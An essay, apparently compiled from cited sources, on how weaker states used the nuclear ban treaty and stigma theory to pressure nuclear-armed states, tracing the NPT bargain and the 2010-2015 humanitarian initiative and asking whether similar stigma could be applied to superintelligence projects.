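# How weaker states used the nuclear ban treaty to stigmatize the nuclear powers, and whether they could do the same to superintelligence projects

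## The nuclear ban treaty and the nuclear order it challenges

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or nuclear ban treaty, outlaws nuclear weapons for every state that joins it. At a United Nations conference on 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the text and one voted against. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not help anyone else do so or let another state keep nuclear weapons on their territory. When the first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Together, these 101 states are just over half of the 197 that could join. None of them has nuclear weapons, according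 to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the TPNW places no legal duty on any state that now has nuclear weapons, as its supporters knew when they wrote it. Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*, describe its main goal as indirect: to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, stigmatize the states that keep them, and so start a debate inside those states and their allies. Beatrice Fihn, then head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition of civil society groups behind the treaty, argued that stigma makes the weapons seem unacceptable, and that keeping them may then clash with a government's view of what kind of country it leads (quoted in Sauer and Reveraert 2018). A similar imbalance of power now exists in artificial intelligence.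 Companies in the United States and China are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, while most other states have no such project and little influence over the existing ones.

### The bargain of 1968

The order that the ban's supporters wanted to change rests on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to which all but five of the world's states belong. The treaty text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that test: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China, which had exploded its first bomb in 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it can never qualify under this definition.

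Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. The other parties promise not to receive, build or otherwise acquire them, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to the technology. Article VI obliges every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and bring about nuclear disarmament.

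The promise in Article II is more precise than the one in Article VI. A state that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II, and inspectors may catch it. Article VI has no deadline, no warhead numbers and no inspectors, so a government can hold talks for decades and maintain that it is complying. The political scientists Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, call Article VI's wording vague but still regard it as the essential condition on which the non-nuclear states accepted the ban on acquiring weapons.

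Much the same exchange took place in 1995, when the NPT's first 25-year term ran out and its members had to decide whether to extend it, which they did indefinitely. Müller and Wunderlich write that many non-nuclear states agreed in return for commitments to a treaty banning nuclear tests, negotiations on the material used to make bombs, and further cuts in the arsenals. After that, non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse.

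The NPT's parties have never agreed on how important disarmament is relative to nonproliferation. The recognized nuclear powers, except China, treat stopping the spread of weapons as the treaty's overriding purpose, while most non-nuclear states give disarmament equal weight. A majority cannot settle this by amending the treaty, because Article VIII requires all five nuclear-weapon states to vote for and ratify any amendment. This is largely why a new rule on possession had to come from outside the NPT.

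Both sides can cite the disarmament record. Stockpiles are far smaller than they were in the Cold War, but *World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts about 12,187 nuclear weapons in nine states at the start of 2026, some 4,012 of them deployed with operational forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. As allAfrica reported, that left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, and the latest NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus.

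### Owners, hosts and allies

Many states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally to deter attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation on their behalf, an arrangement diplomats call a nuclear umbrella. Some also host the ally's weapons. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly survey that measures all 197 states against the TPNW, gives the following numbers.

| Class of state | Number | Members or examples |
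|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 9 | The five that the NPT recognizes (United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China), plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea |
| Umbrella states | 33 | The 29 NATO members without their own weapons, such as Germany, Poland and Canada; Australia, Japan and South Korea; Belarus, under Russian protection |
| Host states | 7 | Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Belarus |
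| States outside any nuclear alliance | 155 | Austria, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |

The table also counts the seven hosts in other categories, the United Kingdom as nuclear-armed and the other six as umbrella states. Governments seldom confirm where nuclear weapons are, so the list of hosts rests partly on judgement, and Norwegian People's Aid supports the ban. But the broad proportions are not in much doubt. Nearly four-fifths of the world's states base their defence on non-nuclear means alone, while the other 42 rely at least partly on nuclear weapons.

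All the TPNW's parties and signatories come from among the 155, but some states outside nuclear alliances still dislike the treaty. Argentina and Ukraine have voted against it at the UN, and Switzerland counts as undecided, though it was one of the treaty's early backers. Sauer and Reveraert name Switzerland, Norway, Austria, Mexico and Brazil as "middle powers" (states with real economic or diplomatic weight that rank below the great powers) active in the humanitarian initiative. This diplomatic movement began around 2010 and recast nuclear weapons as a question of human harm. Of the five, only Austria and Mexico have become parties to the treaty. Brazil has signed but not ratified it, and Norway, a NATO member that hosted the movement's first conference in 2013, now opposes it.

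### Norms, taboos and stigmas

People arguing over the ban often use the word "norm" loosely. Müller and Wunderlich define a norm as a shared understanding about appropriate behaviour. A norm can persist even when people break it or disagree about what it requires; most drivers who exceed the speed limit would still agree that there should be one. Müller and Wunderlich find four norms in the nuclear order: avoid using the weapons, act with enough political restraint to keep crises from escalating, do not acquire the weapons if you lack them, and disarm. Governments contest all four. The TPNW turns the norms on use, acquisition and disarmament into one categorical prohibition and leaves out political restraint.

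A taboo is much stronger, a prohibition so widely felt that people hardly consider breaking it. Cannibalism is the usual example. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist who did most to establish the idea of a nuclear taboo, starts from what American leaders expected in the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought that smaller nuclear weapons would inevitably gain conventional status. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Instead, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the idea now provokes general revulsion.

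According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, Tannenwald gives part of the credit to grassroots antinuclear movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations. This is some precedent for weak actors changing how strong ones regard their own weapons. The strength of the precedent is hard to judge, because she also credits the superpower stalemate, and fear of retaliation would have restrained the superpowers anyway.

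The taboo covers using nuclear weapons but leaves owning them respectable, a limit that matters a great deal for the TPNW. According to Tannenwald, as cited by Sauer and Reveraert, American leaders came to believe that they should not really use the weapons, but they were unwilling to give up nuclear deterrence. Without breaking the taboo, a government can keep thousands of warheads, train crews to launch them and replace them when they age. The taboo may even make possession easier to defend, since an owner can say its arsenal exists only to prevent nuclear weapons from being used.

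In a 2010 interview with SGI Quarterly, a magazine of the Buddhist organization Soka Gakkai International, Tannenwald argued that the NPT's disarmament clause already sets a norm of non-possession for everyone, including the nuclear powers, and that the problem is carrying it out. This is a fair reading of the treaty. It also shows that a written norm can do little if a state can break it without losing standing with others.

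The sociologist Erving Goffman defined stigma in 1963 as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". A taboo applies to an act, whereas a stigma applies to whoever has the attribute, as a prison record follows a person long after release. Societies differ in which attributes they treat as discrediting, and Goffman added that the bearer must share the society's beliefs about what is shameful. This condition has caused the ban's supporters much difficulty, because a government that is proud of its bomb does not meet it.

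### How the same weapon brings disgrace or rank

Before 2017, nuclear weapons carried a stigma for only some of their owners. Because nearly every state has joined the NPT, a state that breaks it or stays outside it stands out, and Sauer and Reveraert conclude that the treaty has effectively stigmatized such states, North Korea above all. North Korea is stigmatized for getting the bomb when the rules forbade it. The stigma serves to stop the weapons from spreading and does not apply to states that the same rules recognize as owners. It is also uneven among the outsiders. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and so broke no promise under it.

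For the five recognized powers, the effect was the opposite. They became what Sauer and Reveraert call a small and exclusive club, although the NPT does not make their arsenals permanently legitimate. It defines a nuclear-weapon state only "for the purposes of this Treaty", and Article VI calls for negotiations on disarmament. The same five states have a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, and the bomb and the seat both came to look like marks of great-power status. Charles de Gaulle saw a French bomb as a symbol of the independence France needed to remain a great power in its own eyes and in those of others. In 2015 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote that scrapping Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear force, would signal that the country no longer wished to be taken seriously.

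The TPNW's supporters set out to reverse this asymmetry. Their treaty has no cut-off date and no recognized owners, so it prohibits French and North Korean warheads alike. They also attack the idea that some governments can be trusted with the bomb. "There is no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability," Melissa Parke, ICAN's current director, told the 2026 review conference, as allAfrica reported. The conference's president came from South Africa, a party to the treaty that once built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily dismantled them.

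### Superintelligence and the states without it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the strongest ones, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind. Superintelligence would go well beyond today's models, and some of these companies openly aim to build it. Since September 2026, the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so an American official who praises it may only mean something like an office chatbot.

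In AI, "middle power" usually means a state with a sizeable economy or active diplomacy but no frontier developer on its soil. Such states resemble the 155 in that they would share the harm if a superintelligence project went badly wrong, without having had a say in the decision to build it. Unlike with nuclear weapons, however, no treaty divides AI developers into permitted and forbidden ones, and no state is a pariah for training a large model. The nuclear campaigners could try to extend the stigma North Korea already bore to more respectable nuclear states. States that wanted to stigmatize American and Chinese superintelligence projects would have to create the stigma from nothing, while both governments treat leadership in AI as a source of prestige. Whether they could succeed depends first on how a stigma can take hold when its targets are stronger than the states imposing it.

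## Theory: how stigma could work against powerful states

Goffman traced stigma to a gap between the attributes a person has and those society expects, and he called the people who meet the expectations "normals". In his account, the bearer of a stigma must share the normals' beliefs. This explains why stigma can change behaviour, since a person who shares those beliefs feels the gap and may try to close it. Without them, a person may suffer from other people's contempt but has no reason to feel ashamed.

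A nuclear-armed government would therefore have to judge its own arsenal partly by the standards of states without one. The ban's advocates argue that the nuclear powers already do this to some extent. Sauer and Reveraert note that at the 2010 NPT review conference, the five recognized nuclear powers joined the other parties in expressing "deep concern" about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear use. This is weak evidence of a shared standard on possession, because supporters of deterrence can also agree that nuclear war would be catastrophic. In their view, the prospect of catastrophe is what stops enemies from attacking.

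### Why stigma needs power

In *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001), the sociologists Link and Phelan divide stigmatization into four parts. Labelling means picking out and naming one difference between people while ignoring others. Stereotyping attaches bad qualities to the label. Separation divides "us" from "them". Finally, the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination, for example when they look for work or housing.

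Many attempts to stigmatize never cause a loss of status. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, gives the example of the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt they appear to be. The index labels countries and affects how much aid they get, but she reserves the word "stigmatization" for cases that include real loss of status and discrimination. The TPNW lets its supporters label nuclear-armed states as having weapons that a treaty prohibits. Campaigners can also supply the stereotype and the separation, but status loss is much harder to bring about.

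Stigmatizing a more powerful party is harder because, according to Link and Phelan, power "is essential to the social production of stigma". They cite how the English stigmatized the Dutch in the eighteenth century, Americans the Irish in the nineteenth, and Nazi Germany the Jews. *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* has a stricter definition, in which stigmatization is "entirely contingent on access to social, economic and political power". Prisoners may all despise their guards, but a guard does not lose his job or his friends because of it. The states behind the TPNW seem to be in the prisoners' position, since they want to discredit governments with larger armies and economies than their own.

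Sauer and Reveraert answer with a distinction from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She used "strength" for what a single person or object has independently of others, and "power" for the human ability "to act in concert", which only a group can have and which rests on consent. By these definitions, a nuclear arsenal gives its owner strength, while power could belong to the non-nuclear states, which have always been the large majority. Arendt added that a small, well-organized group can rule a large, badly organized one.

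Sauer and Reveraert argue that this describes nuclear politics before 2010. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, sponsored non-binding UN resolutions year after year, and the nuclear powers calmed discontent with promises at NPT conferences. The humanitarian initiative then gave non-nuclear states outside alliances a common argument, and they began to use their numbers.

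Arendt's distinction answers only part of the objection. It explains how 122 states could write a new rule without anyone's permission, but those states still lack the power Link and Phelan had in mind, which is control over things the target wants. A UN majority cannot take away a permanent seat on the Security Council or break up an American alliance. Its members could refuse trade or port visits, but most of them would lose more from that than the nuclear powers would. Sauer and Reveraert themselves concede that organizing also cannot make a state that is proud of its nuclear weapons care what the majority thinks.

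### Germany, Austria and Cuba

Adler-Nissen's work is the main source on how stigma works between states. She calls the states that try to impose a stigma the "audience of normals," whether or not they succeed. The targeted states respond strategically rather than simply accepting the blame, and sometimes they blame their accusers in return.

West Germany accepted its stigma. After the war the Allies occupied the country, and at first American soldiers were not even supposed to talk to German children. West Germany joined the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and NATO in 1955 rather than seeking out other outcasts, and from the 1980s its political and cultural leaders confronted the Nazi past in public, with memorials and museums. By 2007 the roles had changed enough that when Poland's prime minister said his country would deserve more votes in the European Union if the Nazis had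 not killed so many Poles, other members criticized Poland for living in the past.

Austria rejected the stigma that other EU members tried to impose on it in 2000, after Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party joined its government. The other 14 members froze bilateral relations, banned ambassadorial meetings and stopped supporting Austrian candidates for international posts. At one summit, leaders skipped the group photograph to avoid standing next to the Austrian chancellor. Austria's leaders did not dispute that Nazi sympathies would be disgraceful, but they denied having any and said that a government chosen in free elections met Europe's democratic standards. Smaller members such as Denmark began to sympathize with Austria. After seven months, with the Freedom Party still in office, the 14 accepted a report that declared the sanctions effective and recommended lifting them. The report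 also found that the sanctions had strengthened the party.

Cuba took pride in its stigma. The United States imposed an embargo in 1960, had Cuba expelled from the Organization of American States in 1962, and pressed its allies to stop trading with the island. Cuba's leaders presented communism as a superior model and sent soldiers and aid to friendly movements abroad. In Goffman's phrase, they built a "separate system of honor", in which American hostility counted in their favour. Soviet subsidies made this possible, though Cuba kept up the policy after the Soviet Union collapsed.

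In all three cases the states imposing the stigma were stronger than the target, and two of the three attempts still failed. Germany gave in after total defeat, when it had a rewarding way back to good standing. Adler-Nissen also cites Ayşe Zarakol's study of Turkey, Japan and Russia, three countries that accepted Western standards after losing to the West. None of these cases is a precedent for weak states shaming strong ones. Adler-Nissen expects a target's response to depend on its resources and how far it shares the underlying norms, and she writes that very powerful states "may feel they can ignore international shaming". Her theory therefore predicts that the nuclear powers will reject the stigma or take pride in it.

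### Five ways to respond

Sauer and Reveraert combine Adler-Nissen's three responses to stigma with two from the communication scholar Rebecca Meisenbach. The resulting typology covers the nuclear-armed states and their allies.

| Response | What the target does | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Hides the attribute, or stays away from places where others will raise it | Israel neither confirms nor denies having the bomb |
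| Rejection | Accepts that such a stigma exists but denies that it applies | A recognized power says the NPT makes its arsenal lawful |
| Counter-stigmatization | Presents the attribute as serving a higher purpose | A government says its weapons keep the peace |
| Evasion | Admits the attribute but blames someone else for it | India points to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan to India |
| Recognition | Accepts the judgement and changes | South Africa dismantled its arsenal |

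Only recognition leads to disarmament, while rejection and counter-stigmatization may make it less likely. The categories help sort official statements but don't reliably show whether a stigma exists. Sauer and Reveraert interpret the nuclear powers' absence from the ban negotiations as avoidance, but a government that felt no stigma would also have stayed away. A change in what a government does or is willing to defend in public is better evidence of stigma.

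South Africa is their best case of recognition, though not a clear one. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President F. W. de Klerk called giving up the bomb an essential part of the country's passage from "pariah state" to accepted member of the family of nations. But South Africa was a pariah mainly because of apartheid, and it disarmed as part of a much larger change of regime. The wish to be respectable again cannot be separated from the other reasons for disarming.

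### From a legal ban to a change of policy

ICAN's leaders knew this literature. A scholar who took part in the campaign's work at the UN writes in E-International Relations that the leaders set out to make pariahs of nuclear weapons and their defenders. They did not expect the treaty to work through inspections or force. Beatrice Fihn and Ray Acheson, another ICAN leader, laid out their theory, which has four links.

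A treaty first makes nuclear weapons illegal for its parties, as earlier treaties did for chemical and biological weapons. The prohibition then takes away the weapons' legitimacy, so they look less like a sign of rank and more like contraband. This makes them less attractive to governments that want to be, in Acheson and Fihn's words, "in good standing in the international community", and people inside democracies and alliances press those governments to explain themselves. Eventually a government changes its policy, which makes it harder for the next one to hold out.

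The theory depends mostly on the third link, for which Sauer and Reveraert describe a top-down and a bottom-up mechanism. In the top-down mechanism, leaders come to believe that the norm is right, or that their country's image depends on following it. Sauer and Reveraert think this is unlikely in the short term, because the habits of nuclear planning change slowly and the military and industrial bodies involved want to keep their budgets. The bottom-up mechanism relies on pressure from voters, parliaments, journalists and campaign groups. Banks and pension funds can add to this pressure if they stop investing in the companies that make the weapons.

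The Netherlands, a NATO member that hosts American nuclear bombs, is the clearest early example. The peace organization PAX collected 40,000 signatures, which under Dutch rules forced a parliamentary debate in April 2016. The government then abstained in the vote on opening negotiations, while the other NATO members voted against, and it was the only NATO government to attend the talks. It ended by casting the only vote against the treaty. Public pressure got the Dutch government to take part but not to give up a policy on which its alliance depended.

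One statistical study supports this. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* covers all 197 states, sorts them into 14 regional groups, and finds that a state is significantly more likely to commit when its neighbours have. It also finds that this pressure works only where joining does not seem to weaken national security. This second finding is less informative than the first, because the study counts security as weakened whenever a state has nuclear weapons or an ally's protection, and no such state has joined. It shows that the pressure has not yet persuaded the states that matter most, but it doesn't explain why.

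Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under pressure. In 2018 the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, had said he would never use the weapons, and the Scottish National Party opposed them. Ruzicka (2018), in *The next great hope*, drew the opposite conclusion from voting in the House of Commons. In July 2016, after less than a day's debate, MPs approved new nuclear submarines by a majority of 355, up from 248 under Tony Blair a decade earlier.

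States can pass a prohibition and withdraw legitimacy without any help from inside the nuclear powers. The bottom-up mechanism, however, depends on an open society, where people can publish criticism, organize around it and vote on it. It is largely unavailable in Russia and China, where a campaign group cannot force a debate or threaten the government with electoral defeat. Stigma there can work only through the leaders' concern for their own standing and whatever penalties other states can impose.

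Those can matter in undemocratic states too. Sauer and Reveraert mention Belarus and Kazakhstan, whose leaders gave up Soviet weapons after concluding, under Western pressure, that the disadvantages of keeping them outweighed the benefits. But both were new, weak states dealing with much stronger ones, so they are limited evidence of how Russia or China would respond. Russia and China seek support from the developing countries that make up much of the treaty's membership, so those countries' opinion matters to them somewhat, though probably less than their nuclear weapons do.

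Stigma, if it works at all, will therefore work first on the United States, Britain, France and their allies. Ruzicka agrees that liberal democracies are more open to this kind of legal pressure, except perhaps France. A British minister can cite Russia's untouched arsenal as a reason to keep Britain's, which is evasion in Sauer and Reveraert's sense. Campaigners can reply that any reduction lowers the risk that nuclear weapons will be used, but this will not persuade someone who believes that deterrence prevents war.

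### Is the weapon or its owner the disgrace?

Sociologists of stigma write mostly about people, but most writers on nuclear arms speak of stigmatizing the weapons, which officials of nuclear-armed states prefer. Sauer and Reveraert think this makes no sense for the non-nuclear states, which have to stigmatize the owners because they want to change what the owners do.

There are still good reasons to start with the weapon. Considine (2019), who observed the final negotiations and interviewed campaigners, points out in *Contests of legitimacy and value* that focusing on the weapon rules out any argument over who is responsible enough to have the bomb. A diplomat can also condemn a weapon without insulting a trading partner.

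The drawback, in Considine's analysis, is that people can find a weapon abhorrent and still think it legitimate to own, as the nuclear taboo shows. Deterrence even draws on that horror, because the weapon's value comes from the threat to do something unspeakable.

In practice, ICAN did both. According to the account in E-International Relations, activists told diplomats that they had "blood on their hands" and called nuclear-allied states "weasels" so often that some of those states' diplomats adopted the name. This could mean that the insult had stung, or equally that it had become a joke, which is a mild form of counter-stigmatization. Blaming owners directly is more likely to produce a reaction, but the reaction may be defiance.

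### Objections to the theory

Critics who call the treaty polarizing worry about defiance. A stigmatized government may become more determined to keep its weapons, much as the EU's sanctions strengthened Haider's party. Sauer and Reveraert cite the political scientist Michal Onderco for the charge of polarization. Considine cites critics, including Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, whose related concerns include that the ban could weaken the norm against using nuclear weapons and that it neglects states' security.

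Ritchie (2022), in *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*, replies that talk of polarization treats a real disagreement as a disorder. Such talk lets self-described bridge-builders ask for consensus without discussing the ban's arguments. One of them, Heather Williams, suggested that NPT meetings might avoid debating the TPNW altogether. The division is also older than the treaty, which grew out of decades of frustration over disarmament. Considine adds that participation in the NPT's preparatory meetings rose after the TPNW appeared, so the ban did not drive states away from the older treaty. These are fair answers about where the division came from, but they do not settle whether shaming makes nuclear-armed governments more stubborn.

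Ruzicka makes a more fundamental objection, based on classical realism, which explains international politics mainly through power. He argues that the humanitarian approach depends on two doubtful assumptions: that every state will come to see nuclear weapons as worthless, and that all states are equally unwilling to bear a stigma. Governments often call nuclear weapons the ultimate guarantee of national survival, which no one has ever said of landmines. India and North Korea both expected condemnation for going nuclear and accepted it for the sake of security or status.

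The consequences for each also differed greatly. North Korea has endured decades of sanctions, while India has gained entry to international bodies that normally require NPT membership. Ruzicka concludes that enforcing a stigma is a political decision that other governments make only when it suits them. He also fears that the treaty will be a palliative that keeps diplomats busy with legal details while the nuclear powers modernize their arsenals.

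The usual reply, made by Considine and by Sauer and Reveraert, draws on Adam Bower's work on landmines. Bower found that the United States, Russia and China changed their conduct, and how they justified it, in response to a mine ban they never joined. Law can therefore affect states that reject it, although mines were never as valuable to these states as nuclear weapons are. Ruzicka also uses a very demanding standard for success. Abolition may require every state to stop valuing the bomb, but a smaller success would require only that one wavering owner or host decide nuclear weapons are more trouble than they are worth. His point about India is harder to answer, because it shows that states relax even a widely shared rule for a country they want as a partner.

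Considine argues that the TPNW's supporters keep reinforcing what they are trying to undermine. The five recognized nuclear powers cite the NPT to defend their arsenals, and they and other nuclear-armed states also argue that a sovereign state may do what it must to survive. Yet the TPNW's preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament, and its supporters kept a clause that lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests". As the Palestinian delegation observed, nuclear-armed states justify their weapons in similar language. Considine suggests that supporters would need to challenge the existing order more openly, for instance by dropping some of their routine praise for the NPT.

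Supporters argue that the ban is legally compatible with the NPT because it is one of the "effective measures" that Article VI calls for. They also avoid attacking the NPT for practical reasons, since it protects them from nuclear-armed neighbours and an attack would confirm what their critics say about the ban. These are good reasons for caution, but their caution leaves the five powers with their best defence for having nuclear weapons.

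Ritchie supports the ban, but his analysis may pose the most serious problem for a theory built on Goffman. He identifies two main worldviews in statements by governments and campaign groups since 2010, and he considers them incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for judging between them. In one, states are predatory and nuclear weapons are a permanent necessity. The other starts from the people the weapons have harmed, including those near test sites in Algeria, the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan, and treats the weapons as part of a wider system of domination. If he is right, the two sides lack the shared standard that stigma requires.

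Ritchie does not expect persuasion to close this gap. He expects a long struggle between adversaries who accept each other's right to take part, during which new coalitions may form. He also notes that views differ within states and change over time. These internal differences give the campaign a way around Goffman's condition. A defence ministry need not share the standards of Austria or Mexico if enough of its own country's citizens do and can pressure it to respond. The stigma would then begin in domestic debate, in terms supplied by foreign governments.

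### Conditions for stigma to work

A stigma imposed by weaker states is likely to change a powerful state's conduct only when most of these conditions hold:

- Leaders, or a large part of the public, in the target state accept the standard by which others condemn it.
- The condemning states stay organized and apply the standard to friends as well as enemies.
- Condemnation costs the target something it wants, such as allies, investment, votes or rank.
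- People inside the target state can take up the criticism and press their government without being silenced.
- No respected treaty or rival group of states offers the target a way to keep both the condemned thing and its honour.
- The target values what it would have to give up less than the standing it would lose by keeping it.

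## The negotiating record: how non-nuclear states made the treaty

In 2005 the non-nuclear states were numerous but had no common plan. That year's NPT review conference failed after the Bush administration, backed by Russia and France, refused to honour earlier disarmament commitments, arguing that a previous government had made them. Müller and Wunderlich regard this as the end of step-by-step disarmament under the NPT. Under that approach, states carry out one agreed measure before negotiating the next, so it cannot work if each new government may discard its predecessor's promises.

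Ronald McCoy, a leader of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, concluded that campaigners should copy the process that had produced the 1997 landmine ban against the wishes of great powers. According to *The TPNW enters into force* (de Champchesnel, 2021), McCoy proposed bringing several organizations together, finding like-minded governments and pressing for a treaty, and he also thought of the name ICAN. The physicians' Australian branch found the money, and the campaign launched in 2007, first in Melbourne and then at an NPT meeting in Vienna.

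Before ICAN took up the ban treaty, it wanted a nuclear weapons convention, a full disarmament agreement with deadlines, inspections and rules for dismantling warheads. Legal groups had drafted a model in the 1990s, Costa Rica had submitted it to the UN General Assembly in 1997, and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had endorsed it in 2008. More and more delegations said they supported the idea, but de Champchesnel considers it hopeless in the international climate of the time.

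### The phrase of 2010

Some officials were coming to similar conclusions. In 2009 and 2010, people who had worked together on the cluster munitions ban began to discuss nuclear weapons over lunch. *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018) traces the humanitarian initiative to these meetings. The participants believed that no clever technical proposal would bring disarmament while governments still saw the weapons as legitimate or even prestigious, so they decided to change the terms of the debate first.

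Norway belonged to NATO, but its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, publicly doubted that nuclear disarmament required consensus. In *Disarmament*, a speech in Oslo that February, Støre (2010) said he thought it possible to develop norms against the weapons, and "even to outlaw them, without a consensus decision". He also said that NATO had to keep defending its members and that Norway would try to change the alliance's nuclear doctrine from within.

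At the NPT review conference that May, Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland led the push to include the phrase "catastrophic humanitarian consequences". The nuclear powers watered down many of the disarmament proposals but accepted the phrase, which committed them to nothing. Ritchie and Egeland argue that it still gave supporters political cover. Governments that wanted to discuss the effects of nuclear war could now cite a document the nuclear powers had approved. Norway later presented its Oslo conference as a follow-up to the NPT.

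Supporters then recruited other governments through a series of joint statements. In the first, which Switzerland read out in 2012, 16 states, including two NATO members, Denmark and Norway, declared that no one should use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances". A state without nuclear weapons could sign this without changing any policy, and signing got it used to acting with the others. By Ritchie and Egeland's count, 156 states backed the sixth statement, which Austria read out at the 2015 review conference.

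### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Delegates from 127 countries came to Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Conference* (2013). The ministry's later *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* (2018) lists three main conclusions:

- No state or international body could cope with the immediate disaster after a nuclear detonation.
- Past use and testing had shown that the weapons do devastating harm, both at once and over the long term.
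- The effects would not stop at national borders.

The conclusion about borders gave every state a reason to take part, since a country far from any nuclear power could still suffer from a nuclear war. The conclusion about disaster relief brought in doctors and aid workers, who know more about treating burns and radiation sickness than the military planners who usually dominate nuclear debates. The Norwegian government's *Foreword to Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens* cites the Red Cross movement's concern that the world had no adequate capacity to help the victims. Peter Maurer, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in Oslo that the humanitarian perspective had never been at the top of the discussion, according to News in English's *Nuclear weapons conference attracts global crowd*.

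In February 2014, discussion at the conference in Nayarit, Mexico, turned from the harm nuclear weapons cause to the law governing them. Participants pointed to a "legal gap", since treaties banned biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions but not nuclear weapons, the most destructive of all. The United States and Britain stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit but attended the third conference, in Vienna that December. There Austria promised to work to fill the gap and, in words Considine quotes, to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons.

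Austria made this pledge in its own name, so no other delegation could block it. Other governments could add their names when they were ready. Eventually 127 did, and the Austrian Pledge became the Humanitarian Pledge.

Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear testing spoke at these conferences. An ICAN participant wrote in E-International Relations that earlier policy meetings had tended to present survivors as objects of pity, whereas ICAN wanted them to make political demands. A diplomat from a country allied with a nuclear power once scolded the campaign for "politicizing" their testimony. ICAN also publicized accidents and close calls to argue that nuclear weapons are not safe in any government's hands.

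Survivors' testimony describes what nuclear weapons do, which few defenders of deterrence deny. Accident records are harder for those defenders to answer, because a threat meant to prevent war does not prevent accidents. Neither kind of evidence shows whether there would be fewer wars without nuclear weapons, and the conferences did not try to settle that question.

### Diplomats, the Red Cross and campaigners

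Each group could do something the others could not. Diplomats could propose resolutions and vote. The Red Cross had medical experience and a reputation for neutrality. ICAN, which had member organizations in about 100 countries, could criticize governments by name, supply speakers and press undecided states.

Norway paid for much of this. Ritchie and Egeland explain that most think tanks and campaign groups working on nuclear weapons were American and depended on money from nuclear-armed or allied governments or US foundations, so they usually recommended cautious steps. Norway instead funded researchers at the UN's disarmament institute and at a law institute in Oslo, along with groups that had worked on earlier weapons bans. It also helped ICAN set up a Geneva office and made ICAN the official civil society partner for the Oslo conference. ICAN organized a large forum beforehand and got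 to show the assembled states a long campaign film.

Ritchie and Egeland, who are sympathetic to the initiative, add that its networks typically excluded civil society groups that doubted the value of a ban. This kept the message clear, but it also means that civil society appeared united at these meetings partly because doubters had been excluded.

### From a full convention to a simple ban

ICAN changed its goal during these years from a convention to a prohibition. Müller and Wunderlich date the change to 2012, while de Champchesnel says the campaign announced it in 2013 after its leaders had decided privately. ICAN made the change because a convention has to set out how to count, dismantle and verify warheads, which requires the nuclear powers' consent and technical knowledge that mostly belongs to them. States without the weapons can write a prohibition quickly and by themselves.

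ICAN gave up a great deal for this, since a simple ban contains no working system for eliminating any arsenal. Supporters, including Austria's delegate in 2017, replied that prohibition had also come before elimination for biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Washington and Moscow helped negotiate both of those bans.

Most supportive governments settled on a simple ban only after the 2015 NPT review conference. The Norwegian ministry blames that conference's failure on a dispute over a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Müller and Wunderlich emphasize that the nuclear powers blocked disarmament measures they had accepted five years earlier, and that four of them publicly attacked Benno Laggner, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the disarmament talks. Both accounts may be right, because the Middle East dispute could have prevented agreement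 on the final document while the treatment of disarmament persuaded other states to negotiate elsewhere.

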